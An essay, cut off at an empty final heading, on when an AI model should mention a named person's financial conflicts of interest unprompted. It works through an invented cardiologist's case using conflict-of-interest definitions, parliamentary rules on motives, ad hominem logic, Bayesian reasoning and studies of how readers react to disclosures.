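# When an AI assistant should volunteer a named person's conflicts of interest

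## What a conflict of interest is and what it means to volunteer one

People often ask AI assistants to summarise or explain what somebody else has said, and sometimes that person gains if others believe it. Suppose a user pastes in a magazine article and asks for a summary. In the article, Dr Lind, an invented cardiologist, praises a new heart drug. The company that makes the drug pays her consulting fees, but the user hasn't asked about money. The assistant can summarise only the praise, or it can also mention the fees. It can also suggest that the fees explain the praise, but that is a much bigger claim and needs much better evidence.

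Most medical writers use a definition of conflict of interest that goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) describes a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest, such as financial gain. A US Institute of Medicine committee adopted a similar definition in 2009, describing "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. In Dr Lind's case, the primary interest is the health of people who might take the drug, and the secondary interest is her income from its maker. The committee considered secondary interests such as money, promotion and favours to friends legitimate within limits, and objectionable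 only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

A conflict of interest is a risk to judgment. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, explained that to say a conflict exists is to say that, in past experience, circumstances of this kind tend to endanger judgment, even if they distort it in relatively few cases. The conflict therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone, and having one does not prove bias or dishonesty. Dr Lind has a conflict as soon as she is both advising people about the drug and taking the company's money, even if everything she says in its favour is correct.

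"Apparent conflict" and "perceived conflict" are poor hedges. The National Academies committee noted that every conflict of interest involves appearances, because outsiders identify it without knowing the person's actual motives. Calling some conflicts merely perceived suggests that the others are proven corruption. Conflicts do differ in severity, and the committee graded them by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. A consulting contract that runs for years is a more severe conflict than a single speaking fee.

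### Four statements about the same payment

An assistant that knows about Dr Lind's fees could make any of these statements, each stronger than the one before:

1. The drug's maker pays Dr Lind.
2. The payment bears on her praise, because the company that pays her profits if readers believe it.
3. The payment probably affected her praise.
4. She praised the drug because the company pays her.

The first statement reports a tie, the checkable fact behind a conflict of interest, which a payment record can confirm or refute. The second compares the tie with the subject of the claim. Whether the tie gives anyone a reason to doubt the claim is a separate question, known as the ad hominem problem. Saying that Dr Lind has a conflict of interest means roughly the same as the first two statements together.

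A made-up example shows how far the third statement goes beyond the second. Suppose that 80 out of 100 cardiologists whom the company pays would praise the drug, against 60 out of 100 similar cardiologists whom it doesn't pay. Payment clearly makes a difference across the group. But if payment never puts anybody off the drug, about 60 of the 80 would have praised it anyway, and the money changed the verdicts of only 20, or one in four. So if we pick one of the 80 without knowing anything else about her, the payment probably didn't change her verdict. For it to have probably done so, paid cardiologists would have to praise the drug at more than twice the unpaid rate. Even then the two groups would have to be alike in other respects, and they may well not be, since a company has reason to hire doctors who already like its product. The payment might have affected Dr Lind in a smaller way, for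 instance by leading her to leave out a side effect, but an assistant would need evidence from what she wrote to say so.

Only the fourth statement is a motive attribution, a statement about why somebody said or did something. It doesn't follow even from the third. The National Academies committee noted that influence can work unconsciously, so Dr Lind might have come to think well of the drug through years of contact with the company and be entirely sincere. The committee argued for keeping motives out of conflict of interest policy because outsiders usually cannot infer them reliably, and a serious attempt to find out would be intrusive and slow. Thompson added that the people who make the decisions don't always know their own motives. An assistant working from an article and a payment record is less able to judge motives than any of these people.

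Readers may hear the fourth statement even when somebody makes only the first. In *Understanding "interests"*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) report that the professions differ in how they hear the phrase "conflict of interest". A lawyer treats a conflict as something to manage, without shame, whereas a physician may take the phrase as a judgment on her character. Some of the writers they review want to keep the stigma because it might deter people from having conflicts. Others want to remove it, partly because people who fear it may disclose less. An assistant's users presumably include people who hear the phrase either way, which is a reason to name the payment and leave out the label.

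### How the House of Commons separates ties from motives

The rules of the UK House of Commons have long distinguished members' ties from their motives. According to *The Code of Conduct*, members replaced an old convention in 1974 with a rule that anyone speaking in debate must declare any relevant financial interest. Under *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (2023), members must be "open and frank" about such interests, and an interest is relevant if others might reasonably think that it influences what the member says or does. A declaration must tell listeners what the interest is without their having to look it up. Under the guide, neither registering nor declaring an interest implies wrongdoing. *Point of Order* (2026), from Hansard, the official record of debates, records that the MP Alberto Costa apologised in April 2026 for inadvertently failing to declare in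 a debate that he employs his wife. The debate was about the register of interests for members' staff, and the rules on that register apply to her.

Motives get the opposite treatment. Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary practice, has for decades classed certain expressions as unparliamentary. The Clerk of the House listed them in 2012, in the House of Commons' *Use of unparliamentary language*, and the first is "the imputation of false or unavowed motives". Hansard (1973) records a Speaker reading out the same item, also in first place. An unavowed motive is one that the person hasn't admitted to, so "she only says that because they pay her" is a good example. A member can't get round the rule by quoting someone else's accusation. The same point applies to an assistant that might otherwise write that "critics say" Dr Lind sold her opinion.

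Members may still attack what a colleague has said. A Speaker of Canada's House of Commons held in *Privilege / Reflections on a Member* that a member may call another's statement false, wrong or even spurious, provided the member doesn't allege an improper motive or say the colleague knew the statement was untrue. At Westminster, a member can accuse a colleague of misconduct by putting down a substantive motion, which asks the House to decide on that conduct. In 1963 the House debated such a motion about John Profumo, who had admitted making an untrue statement to it. The rule therefore requires members to make these accusations in a separate proceeding rather than in ordinary debate.

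The comparison has limits. Members declare their own interests, while an assistant would be announcing somebody else's. The ban on imputing motives also exists largely to keep debate civil, and a reader deciding whether to take a drug may care less about civility than about the truth. The procedure differs too, since the House of Commons (2023) rules of behaviour require members to tell a colleague before referring to them, unless they are only mentioning in passing something on the public record. Still, the Commons shows that people can require openness about ties while treating claims about motives as a separate and more serious act.

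### Whether beliefs, careers and politics count

Writers in this debate all agree that Dr Lind's fees count as a conflict of interest, but they disagree about whether her ambitions, school of thought or politics would too. An assistant that counted all of these could find a conflict for almost anyone it quoted.

The National Academies committee took a middle position. It listed professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests, but defended policies that concentrate on money, arguing that money is easier to measure and regulate fairly. It did not argue that money corrupts more. The World Association of Medical Editors went further in *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, counting personal relationships, political or religious beliefs, and "intellectual passion" (favouring a position because one has already taken it).

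Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think this is a mistake. They argue that everybody has beliefs, training and a career, and that if all of these are conflicts of interest, conflicts seem too common to do anything about. They offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict. First, a person could in principle get rid of it, as a researcher can sell shares but can't shed her training. Second, it pushes in a consistent direction, as sponsorship tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, because a sponsor can fund and amplify a whole body of research. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships sometimes create conflicts, because they can pass the first two tests.

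Bero and Grundy also worry about who loses from a wide definition of conflict of interest. In *McTear v Imperial Tobacco* (2005), a Scottish judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had given their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. In that analysis, every time an expert stood aside over an "intellectual" conflict, the decision favored the industry, and none of those experts had stood aside for supporting a product.

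Wiersma and colleagues reply that non-financial interests are too powerful to leave out. Reputation and status may influence some people more than money does, and these interests are often intertwined with financial ones. They also question whether anyone can rank interests as primary and secondary in advance. For example, a physician whose own distressed child calls during routine work will put the child first, and few would blame her. This is a fair objection to a rigid hierarchy, but it makes little difference to Dr Lind's case, because Wiersma and colleagues agree that a physician may never knowingly disadvantage a patient for financial gain.

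Bero and Grundy's second test seems the most useful one for someone deciding what to believe, because a listener who knows which way an interest pushes also knows which way to correct. It doesn't exclude beliefs as cleanly as they suggest, since a committed opponent of animal testing will lean in a predictable direction on that subject. But that commitment is often plain from what the person is saying, so a warning about it adds little, while a payment is usually invisible. An assistant can also look up a payment, a shareholding or a job, but it mostly has to guess at ambition or faith. The narrower view therefore looks better for volunteered remarks, though some career facts are both checkable and useful. If Dr Lind led the trial she is praising, an assistant can say so without calling it a conflict of interest.

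The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), holds that a conflict of interest requires an obligation to serve someone or perform a role, and an incentive or divided loyalty that pulls against that obligation. Having interests that conflict with other people's is not enough. Suppose Mr Archer, a well-known investor, argues in interviews against a regulation that would cost his companies money, and Ms Rowe, a private resident, tells a local paper that a proposed building next to her house would be bad for the neighbourhood. Neither has promised anyone impartial advice, so neither has a conflict of interest on Rodwin's definition. By arguing against the regulation, Mr Archer may even be fulfilling his duties to his fellow shareholders.

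In ordinary speech, people would still say that both have a conflict of interest, since each has a stake that could bias their judgment on a question where others want a fair answer. This looser usage does no harm as long as nobody takes it to mean a breach of duty. It will matter more to an assistant that Mr Archer is a public figure whose holdings may not be obvious from an interview, while Ms Rowe is not a public figure and her tie is clear to anyone who learns that she lives next door.

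### When an assistant is volunteering

To volunteer a tie is to mention it when the user hasn't asked about the person's interests. If the user asks "Does the drug company pay Dr Lind?", the assistant is answering a question, and leaving out a payment it knows about would mislead the user. If a hospital asks for background research on her before inviting her to sit on a committee that chooses drugs, the request covers her financial ties. In both cases the user has decided that her interests are relevant. When the user asks only for a summary, the assistant has to decide whether they are relevant, and mentioning the payments will itself suggest that they matter.

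A reasonable person who asks "Can I rely on this article?" would expect the answer to cover who pays the expert, so mentioning the fees is closer to answering than to volunteering. The case is harder when the user asks only for a summary and the magazine itself discloses the fees in a note under the article. An assistant that includes the note is still volunteering the conflict, because the user hasn't asked about it. But it is passing on something that the user supplied and that Dr Lind presumably expected readers to see, which takes much less justification than searching a payments database on its own initiative. If the assistant omits the note, a user who reads only the summary also misses a disclosure that the magazine's own readers got.

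A human adviser faces the same choices, but an assistant may repeat the same remark about Dr Lind to far more people than one adviser could. Dr Lind usually won't see what it told them, so she can't correct a mistake.

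## Deciding whether the interest bears on the question

Before mentioning Dr Lind's fees, an assistant has to decide whether they are material, meaning that they would change a reasonable user's confidence in the answer or what the user does with it. Even large, recent fees can be immaterial. For example, they don't matter if a user asks how many patients took part in the trial Dr Lind describes and the published report gives the number.

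Logic teachers have long been suspicious of bringing up a speaker's interests. An ad hominem argument answers a claim by pointing to something about the person who makes it, and the circumstantial kind points to self-interest or bias. Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that most introductory textbooks treat this as a fallacy, on the grounds that an attack on the person has no bearing on the merits of what she said. An assistant that followed the textbooks strictly would never mention the fees, but that would be right for only some of the things Dr Lind might write.

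### Arguments and testimony

Suppose Dr Lind writes that 4 in 100 patients on the old treatment had a heart attack within five years, compared with 3 in 100 on the new drug, so doctors would have to treat 100 patients for five years to prevent one attack. Anyone with the trial report can check this, and the result is the same whoever pays her. Then suppose she writes that her own patients tolerate the new drug better than anything else she has prescribed. This is testimony, because readers can't see the evidence and can accept the claim only by trusting her.

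Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, treats this kind of attack as the reverse of an appeal to authority. When we take an expert's word, we assume that she is competent, sincere and fair to the other side. If those assumptions can support a belief, evidence against them can weaken it, and a stake in being believed is such evidence. Aikin advises looking for confirmation elsewhere before accepting what such an expert says.

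Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* still defends the strict view. It argues that conflicts of interest can spoil decisions, but that we are the ones who decide whether to accept an argument, so only our own conflicts should worry us. That works for Dr Lind's arithmetic. Aikin points out that many arguments are different, because one more fact can undo them even when every step is reasonable. For example, young people carrying book bags on a college campus are probably students, unless they are also wearing visitors' badges. A reader who can't see whether the arguer left out the badges has to trust her not to have done so. Similarly, Dr Lind's arithmetic may be right, but her readers are still trusting her not to have picked the one good trial out of five.

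In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, the philosopher Douglas Walton classifies the charge of bias as one of five types of ad hominem argument, separate from plain abuse and from accusations of hypocrisy. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, note that a charge of bias is almost the opposite of a charge of hypocrisy, because the critic is complaining that the speaker's views fit her interests too well. In one of their examples, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that acting on it would cost too much. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful, but that people easily mistake it for one that settles the argument.

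Wilma is open to attack whatever she says. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have replied that her own company was helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton's solution is to treat the point about bias as defeasible, meaning that Wilma has to answer it but can. She could admit that people expect this view from a coal company director, and add that an independent agency reached the same conclusion. An assistant should allow for the same kind of answer. If Dr Lind's article cites an independent trial, a summary that mentions her fees should mention the trial too. Claiming that nothing a person says can ever be trusted leaves them no way to answer. Logicians call this poisoning the well, and Krabbe and Walton consider it always fallacious in a discussion that aims to settle a disagreement.

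C. S. Lewis made a related complaint in a 1941 essay, that people had stopped asking whether a claim was wrong and went straight to explaining why somebody believed it. He called this Bulverism, after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy heard his mother answer a point of geometry with "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic. If the arithmetic is wrong, psychology may then help explain the mistake.

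This is good advice when the assistant can work through the sum. Nobody can do that with Dr Lind's remark about her own patients, so an assistant that waited for proof of error would never mention the fees. The assistant can give the fees as a reason for caution without breaking Lewis's rule, because that doesn't assume she is wrong. It would break the rule if it dismissed her praise by saying "She praised the drug because the company pays her", since that explains an error nobody has shown.

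Hitchcock denies that there is any ad hominem fallacy, partly because people rarely offer a personal attack as proof that a claim is false. He cites a letter to a Canadian newspaper that questioned the actress Brigitte Bardot's credentials as a voice of compassion against the seal hunt. The press had covered her appeal mainly because she was famous and had reported no arguments from her, so Hitchcock thinks her standing was relevant. The writer signed the letter as executive vice-president of the Fur Council of Canada, so readers could allow for his interest as well. For an assistant, the dispute between Hitchcock and the textbooks is mostly about the word "fallacy", and the relevance of an interest depends on whether the user has anything besides the person's word to rely on.

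### How far a payment should lower belief

We can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. As Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) explain in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, the effect of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They call the first figure divided by the second the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds, the rule is:

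new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a user is 50% confident that the new heart drug is better than the old one. An independent expert endorses claims like this 90% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, she would endorse 90 of the true and 20 of the false. So if she endorses the claim that the new drug is better, the chance that it is true is 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

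Now suppose that a paid expert endorses 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Out of the same 200 claims, she would endorse 95 true ones and 60 false ones, so an endorsed claim has a 95 in 155 chance of being true, or about 61%. Her endorsement still raises the user's confidence, but by 11 points instead of 32. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 4.5 to about 1.6 because she endorses most of the false claims, even though she also endorses slightly more of the true ones than the independent expert does.

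It also matters whether the verdict goes with or against the expert's interest. The independent expert declines to endorse 10 of the 100 true claims and 80 of the 100 false ones, while the paid expert declines to endorse 5 and 40. If either expert declines to endorse the drug, the user's confidence falls to about 11%. The two results match exactly only because of the numbers chosen here, but the fees give no reason to discount a verdict that goes against the payer's interest.

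Suppose next that the user can see good trial data that would turn up 80% of the time if the drug is better and 4% of the time if it isn't. The data raise confidence from 50% to about 95%. An independent endorsement then raises it to 99%, and a paid one to 97%, so the gap between the two experts shrinks from 21 points to 2. The paid endorsement is still weaker evidence by the same factor, but little doubt remains for either expert to remove. This calculation treats each endorsement as separate from the data. If the expert is only describing a report that the assistant can assess for itself, her endorsement adds nothing and the gap disappears.

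But whoever produced the data may have a conflict of interest too. In the model that Hahn and colleagues use, the reliability of a source multiplies the strength of its message, so evidence from a partly reliable source can raise belief only so far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company designed its trial to come out well whatever the truth, perhaps by testing the drug against too low a dose of its rival. The same data then raise confidence to only about 86%, and no result could raise it past 91%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends disclosing authors' conflicts of interest so that readers can consider them when judging the choice of comparison treatment and the risk that authors reported only the favourable results. So when a user has the trial in front of them, an assistant should pay more attention to who funded and ran it than to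 who pays the expert describing it.

People seem to reason roughly this way when they have the relevant facts. In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, fifty safety studies had a greater advantage over one when the report came from the journal *Science* than when it came from a circular email. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) found that people were very sensitive to whether an attack on a speaker was relevant to the truth of the claim.

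### Whether ties predict conclusions

The 60% in this calculation is invented. If paid experts were as critical of bad drugs as anyone else, their fees would be irrelevant. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, and more of it concerns who funds studies than who pays the people discussing them.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence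 as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. The usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment.

Dr Lind's consulting fees are a personal tie, and the evidence on personal ties is thinner. Lundh and Bero (2017), in *The ties that bind*, describe earlier research on trial authors as conflicting, partly because companies often fund the trials of the same researchers they pay. Ahn and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2017) tried to separate personal ties from company funding in a random sample of 195 drug trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators financial ties come under close scrutiny*, the principal investigator had a financial tie to a drug maker in 103 of the 136 trials with positive results and in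 29 of the 59 with negative results. So 78% of the trials led by someone with a tie had positive results, compared with 52% of the rest.

After adjusting for funding source, sample size and other factors, Ahn and colleagues estimated that the odds of a positive result were 3.37 times as high when the investigator had a tie (1.43 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, it doesn't mean that positive results were three times as common, and the interval is very wide. Industry funding itself had no association with positive results in this analysis, which surprised Lundh, who commented on the study. Keyhani, one of the study's authors, told Wood in *Conflicting Results* that the study couldn't prove cause and effect, though she thought it would be naive to suppose that such ties had no influence.

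A magazine article is more like an opinion piece than a trial. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on such documents. An NHS summary, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reports that across 21 studies, documents by authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device (interval 1.09 to 1.44). The estimate for guidelines alone was also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives an interval of 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect for guidelines. Nejstgaard and colleagues also couldn't tell whether non-financial conflicts make any difference, which is another reason for an assistant to concentrate on money. Lundh and Bero worked on both reviews, so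 the two are less independent than they look.

Later evidence is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Of those funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But these are the most cited trials, and a trial that finds a new treatment useless probably attracts fewer citations. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that suited the funder.

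These studies suggest that the worked example slightly overstates how readily paid experts endorse claims. In the example, they endorse 77.5% of all claims, 1.4 times the 55% that independent experts endorse. If the ratio were 1.26 and paid experts still endorsed 95% of true claims, they would endorse about 44% of false ones. A paid endorsement would then raise confidence from 50% to about 69%, still well short of 82%. This assumes that the whole association comes from paid experts being too generous.

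### Whether companies just back better drugs

That assumption is questionable because companies have every reason to fund drugs that look likely to work. Suppose that 70% of sponsored drugs are better than the alternative, compared with 50% of other drugs, and that every expert judges them as accurately as the independent expert does. Experts would then endorse 69% of sponsored drugs and 55% of the others. Sponsored drugs would be endorsed 1.25 times as often, which is almost exactly what the review of guidelines and opinion pieces found, even though nobody in this example is biased. An endorsement of a sponsored drug should leave the user 91% confident that the drug is better. The association alone therefore doesn't establish whether users should discount paid experts.

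Two findings count against the idea that industry-sponsored studies look more favourable only because industry tests better drugs. Lundh and colleagues found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). Better drugs would not explain conclusions that the results fail to support. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that, in animal research on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, the studies without industry money found larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. These numbers are small and the difference in conclusions could be chance, but it is hard to attribute to industry testing better drugs.

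The objection is also weaker against Dr Lind than against the studies. Her drug is equally likely to work whether she or an unpaid colleague praises it. It may be a good sign that a company believed in the drug enough to develop it, but the user could count that in its favour before hearing from either of them.

A second version of the objection is that companies hire experts who already agree with them. Even if that is true of Dr Lind, the payment is still material. Imagine that ten unpaid cardiologists each judge the drug separately, with the independent expert's accuracy, and that the company then hires one who likes it and arranges for her to write articles. At least one of the ten will almost certainly like the drug if it is better than the old one, but there is an 89% chance of that even if it isn't. Hearing from the company's chosen expert should therefore raise a reader's confidence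 that the drug is better from 50% to only about 53%, even though she is completely sincere and the payment didn't change her opinion. This selection effect is much weaker if the magazine found her without the company's help.

### Five questions to ask in order

An assistant won't know an expert's rate of false endorsements, so it can't do these calculations for real people, but it can ask about the factors they depend on. The order of the questions matters because the first two will often settle the matter before the assistant has to weigh anything.

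1. **Does the answer rest on this person's word?** If the assistant can answer from a trial report, a statute or a calculation, it should do that, and the tie usually drops out. It stays relevant if the person also produced the evidence or chose which parts of it to show.
2. **Does the tie pull in the direction of the claim?** Fees from the drug's maker pull towards praise. If Dr Lind warns about a side effect, they are no reason to doubt her. An assistant might still mention them because they make the warning more convincing, but then it should say that this is why.
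3. **How large and how recent is it?** The National Academies committee's grading by value and length applies here, and an old tie matters less than a current one. The research gives little help with finer grading, since Ahn and colleagues' counts only separate investigators with a tie from those without one. The assistant has to use judgment here, and a tie that looks trivial is a reason to leave it out.
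4. **What does the user stand to lose?** Suppose that switching to a drug that turns out to be no better would cost the user three times as much, in side effects and money, as switching to a better one would gain. Switching then makes sense only for somebody who is more than 75% confident. At 82% the user should switch and at 61% they shouldn't, so the fees decide the matter. If the possible loss and gain were equal, the user would only need to be more than 50% confident, and would switch in either case.
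5. **Does the user already know?** If the user writes "I know she consults for them, but is she right?", repeating it wastes their time. The same goes for a tie that is part of somebody's job title. Nobody needs a warning that a company's chief executive has an interest in its products.

Serious stakes can make up for a modest tie. They can't make up for a tie that has nothing to do with the claim.

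### Dr Lind, Mr Archer and Ms Rowe

When a user asks for a summary of Dr Lind's article, the assistant should mention her fees, because the answers to all five questions favour doing so. Readers have only her word for what she says about her own patients, and the fees give her a reason to praise the drug. Her contract is current, the article is about a heart drug that the reader might end up taking, and nothing suggests that the user knows about the payment. If the same user uploads the full trial report and asks how many heart attacks the drug prevented, the assistant can work that out from the report without mentioning Dr Lind's fees. It should say who paid for the trial if the user wants to know how far to trust the result. If the user only wants to know what "statin" means in her third paragraph, the assistant doesn't need to mention the fees or the trial's funding.

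An assistant should look at claims one at a time. Suppose Mr Archer, the investor who argues against a regulation, says that it repeats an existing law and that his companies will move abroad if it passes. An assistant can check the first claim by comparing the two texts, so his shareholdings are irrelevant to it. The second claim is a forecast about what he and his fellow shareholders will do. Readers have little except his word for it, and he gains if lawmakers believe him, so his stake in those companies is material. The assistant should still check whether the regulation would hurt his companies, because a regulation can help a large company by hurting its smaller rivals more. It should ask the same questions about people on the other side, such as a consultant who supports the regulation and sells advice on complying with it. Aikin warns that people tend to find a personal attack relevant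 when it targets somebody they disagree with, and irrelevant when it targets somebody they like.

Ms Rowe's case is different because living next door to the site gives her both an interest and knowledge of what the street is like at night. If the newspaper says where she lives, an assistant summarising the article can call her a neighbour of the site, which tells the user about both. It doesn't need to add that her house might lose value. If she says the plans break the local height limit, the assistant should check the plans.

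Finally, suppose a user asks for Dr Lind's date of birth. Even if the assistant knows that her fees are large, current and easy to prove, it should give only the date. She isn't making a claim about the drug here, and her date of birth makes no difference to the company.

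## How readers react when a conflict is disclosed

Readers should trust Dr Lind's praise of the drug somewhat less because of her fees, but they shouldn't dismiss it. Disclosing the fees doesn't guarantee that response. In some experiments, people marked a claim down about as much for a consulting contract as for fraud. In others, they gave the same ratings whether or not they had seen a disclosure. When advisers disclosed their own conflicts, the people they advised sometimes ended up worse off.

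### Readers who mark a claim down

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims that were invented or unfamiliar. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student read six of the claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, such as the news that the powder's maker had paid Dr Martinez as a consultant for over eight years. They rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table gives the average fall in support, in scale points.

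| Criticism added to the claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
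| Other researchers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms had moderate effects that didn't differ significantly from one another. The conflict of interest produced a fall of 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among adults. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect.

Fabricated data give a claim no support, but a paid consultant's honest study gives it some. People who treat the two alike are therefore reacting too strongly to the payment or too weakly to the fraud. The experiment can't show which, because its scale measures how much people favour a claim, not how probable they think it is. Participants also had no other evidence, which is when a financial tie should matter most. Still, an assistant that mentions Dr Lind's fees should expect to harm her more than if it had called her work sloppy.

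Physicians react to funding too, at least when they know that researchers are studying their reaction. Kesselheim and colleagues (*NEJM*, 2012) gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each physician read three summaries, which varied in the trial's rigour and its stated funder (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or none). The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones. But when two trials were equally rigorous, they found the results of the company-funded one less credible and were less willing to act on them. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, a 2012 post on NEJM's blog, notes that they also rated the company-funded trial as less rigorous.

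The journal's editor objected that physicians should judge a trial by the information in the full report. The blog post defends the physicians on the grounds that even an eight-page article can't show every decision that might have distorted a trial's findings. In The Incidental Economist's view, it is rational to trust company trials less if hidden problems are more common in them, but a list of scandals doesn't establish whether they are more common, or by how much. So the physicians were probably right to trust company trials less, but this experiment can't show whether they discounted them by the right amount.

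### Readers who don't react

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, ran a similar test without telling the participants its purpose. They asked 354 French general practitioners to read one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Some summaries named only the funder, some also named the authors' ties to it, and some disclosed neither. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with no disclosure, average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named only the funder (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0) and 0.4 points lower when it also named the authors' ties (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a modest one remains possible.

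*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports much the same result from 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Disclosing company funding made no measurable difference to how credible they found the trial, which they rated an average of 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. Yet they evidently had doubts about drug research in general. They agreed strongly, with an average of 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence study results, and they rated the trial 0.81 points less credible when the new drug came out ahead.

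*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The researchers sent the authors' disclosures to some reviewers and withheld them from others, then compared reviews of the same manuscript. On a five-point scale, reviewers who received the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, against 2.70 for the rest, a difference of 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14). When the authors had declared a conflict, the reviewers who knew about it were, if anything, slightly more generous (2.96 against 2.85). The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a manuscript. Of the reviewers who received disclosures and answered a follow-up survey, 78% remembered seeing them. Reviewers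 also strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

The reviewers weren't necessarily careless. They had the whole manuscript in front of them, so the authors' ties should have mattered less to them than Dr Lind's do to a magazine reader. Many of the ties were also fairly innocent. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 140 reported government funding and only 115 reported commercial funding. For those 115, the two averages were almost identical, but the sample was too small to rule out that reviewers marked them down by as much as a quarter of a point.

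John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do about a conflict. Reviewers could recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or consult another expert, and there is no consensus on which is right. If an assistant says only that "Dr Lind has a conflict of interest", its user won't know what to do about it either.

### Why the results differ

John and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found larger effects because a disclosure stands out more when people read several summaries in a row, and because clinicians know they are supposed to distrust industry funding. Both explanations fit Kesselheim's physicians, who read three summaries and knew the purpose of the study. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and didn't know the purpose of the research.

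Neither reason fully explains Barnes and colleagues' results, because the researchers hid the study's purpose among a dozen unrelated claims. Two other differences are plausible explanations, though none of the experiments varied them one at a time. Barnes and colleagues' participants read about the payment in a plain sentence straight after the claim, whereas the French doctors found it under a heading at the end of a technical summary. The doctors could also judge the trial's methods, while the participants in the foot powder study had nothing else to judge by.

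An assistant's remark about Dr Lind would be more like the sentence about Dr Martinez. It would be short, plainly worded and placed next to her claim, and many of its readers couldn't assess a trial for themselves. Readers are therefore more likely to overreact than to underreact, though a vague warning at the bottom of a long answer could easily have no effect.

### Advisers who disclose their own conflicts

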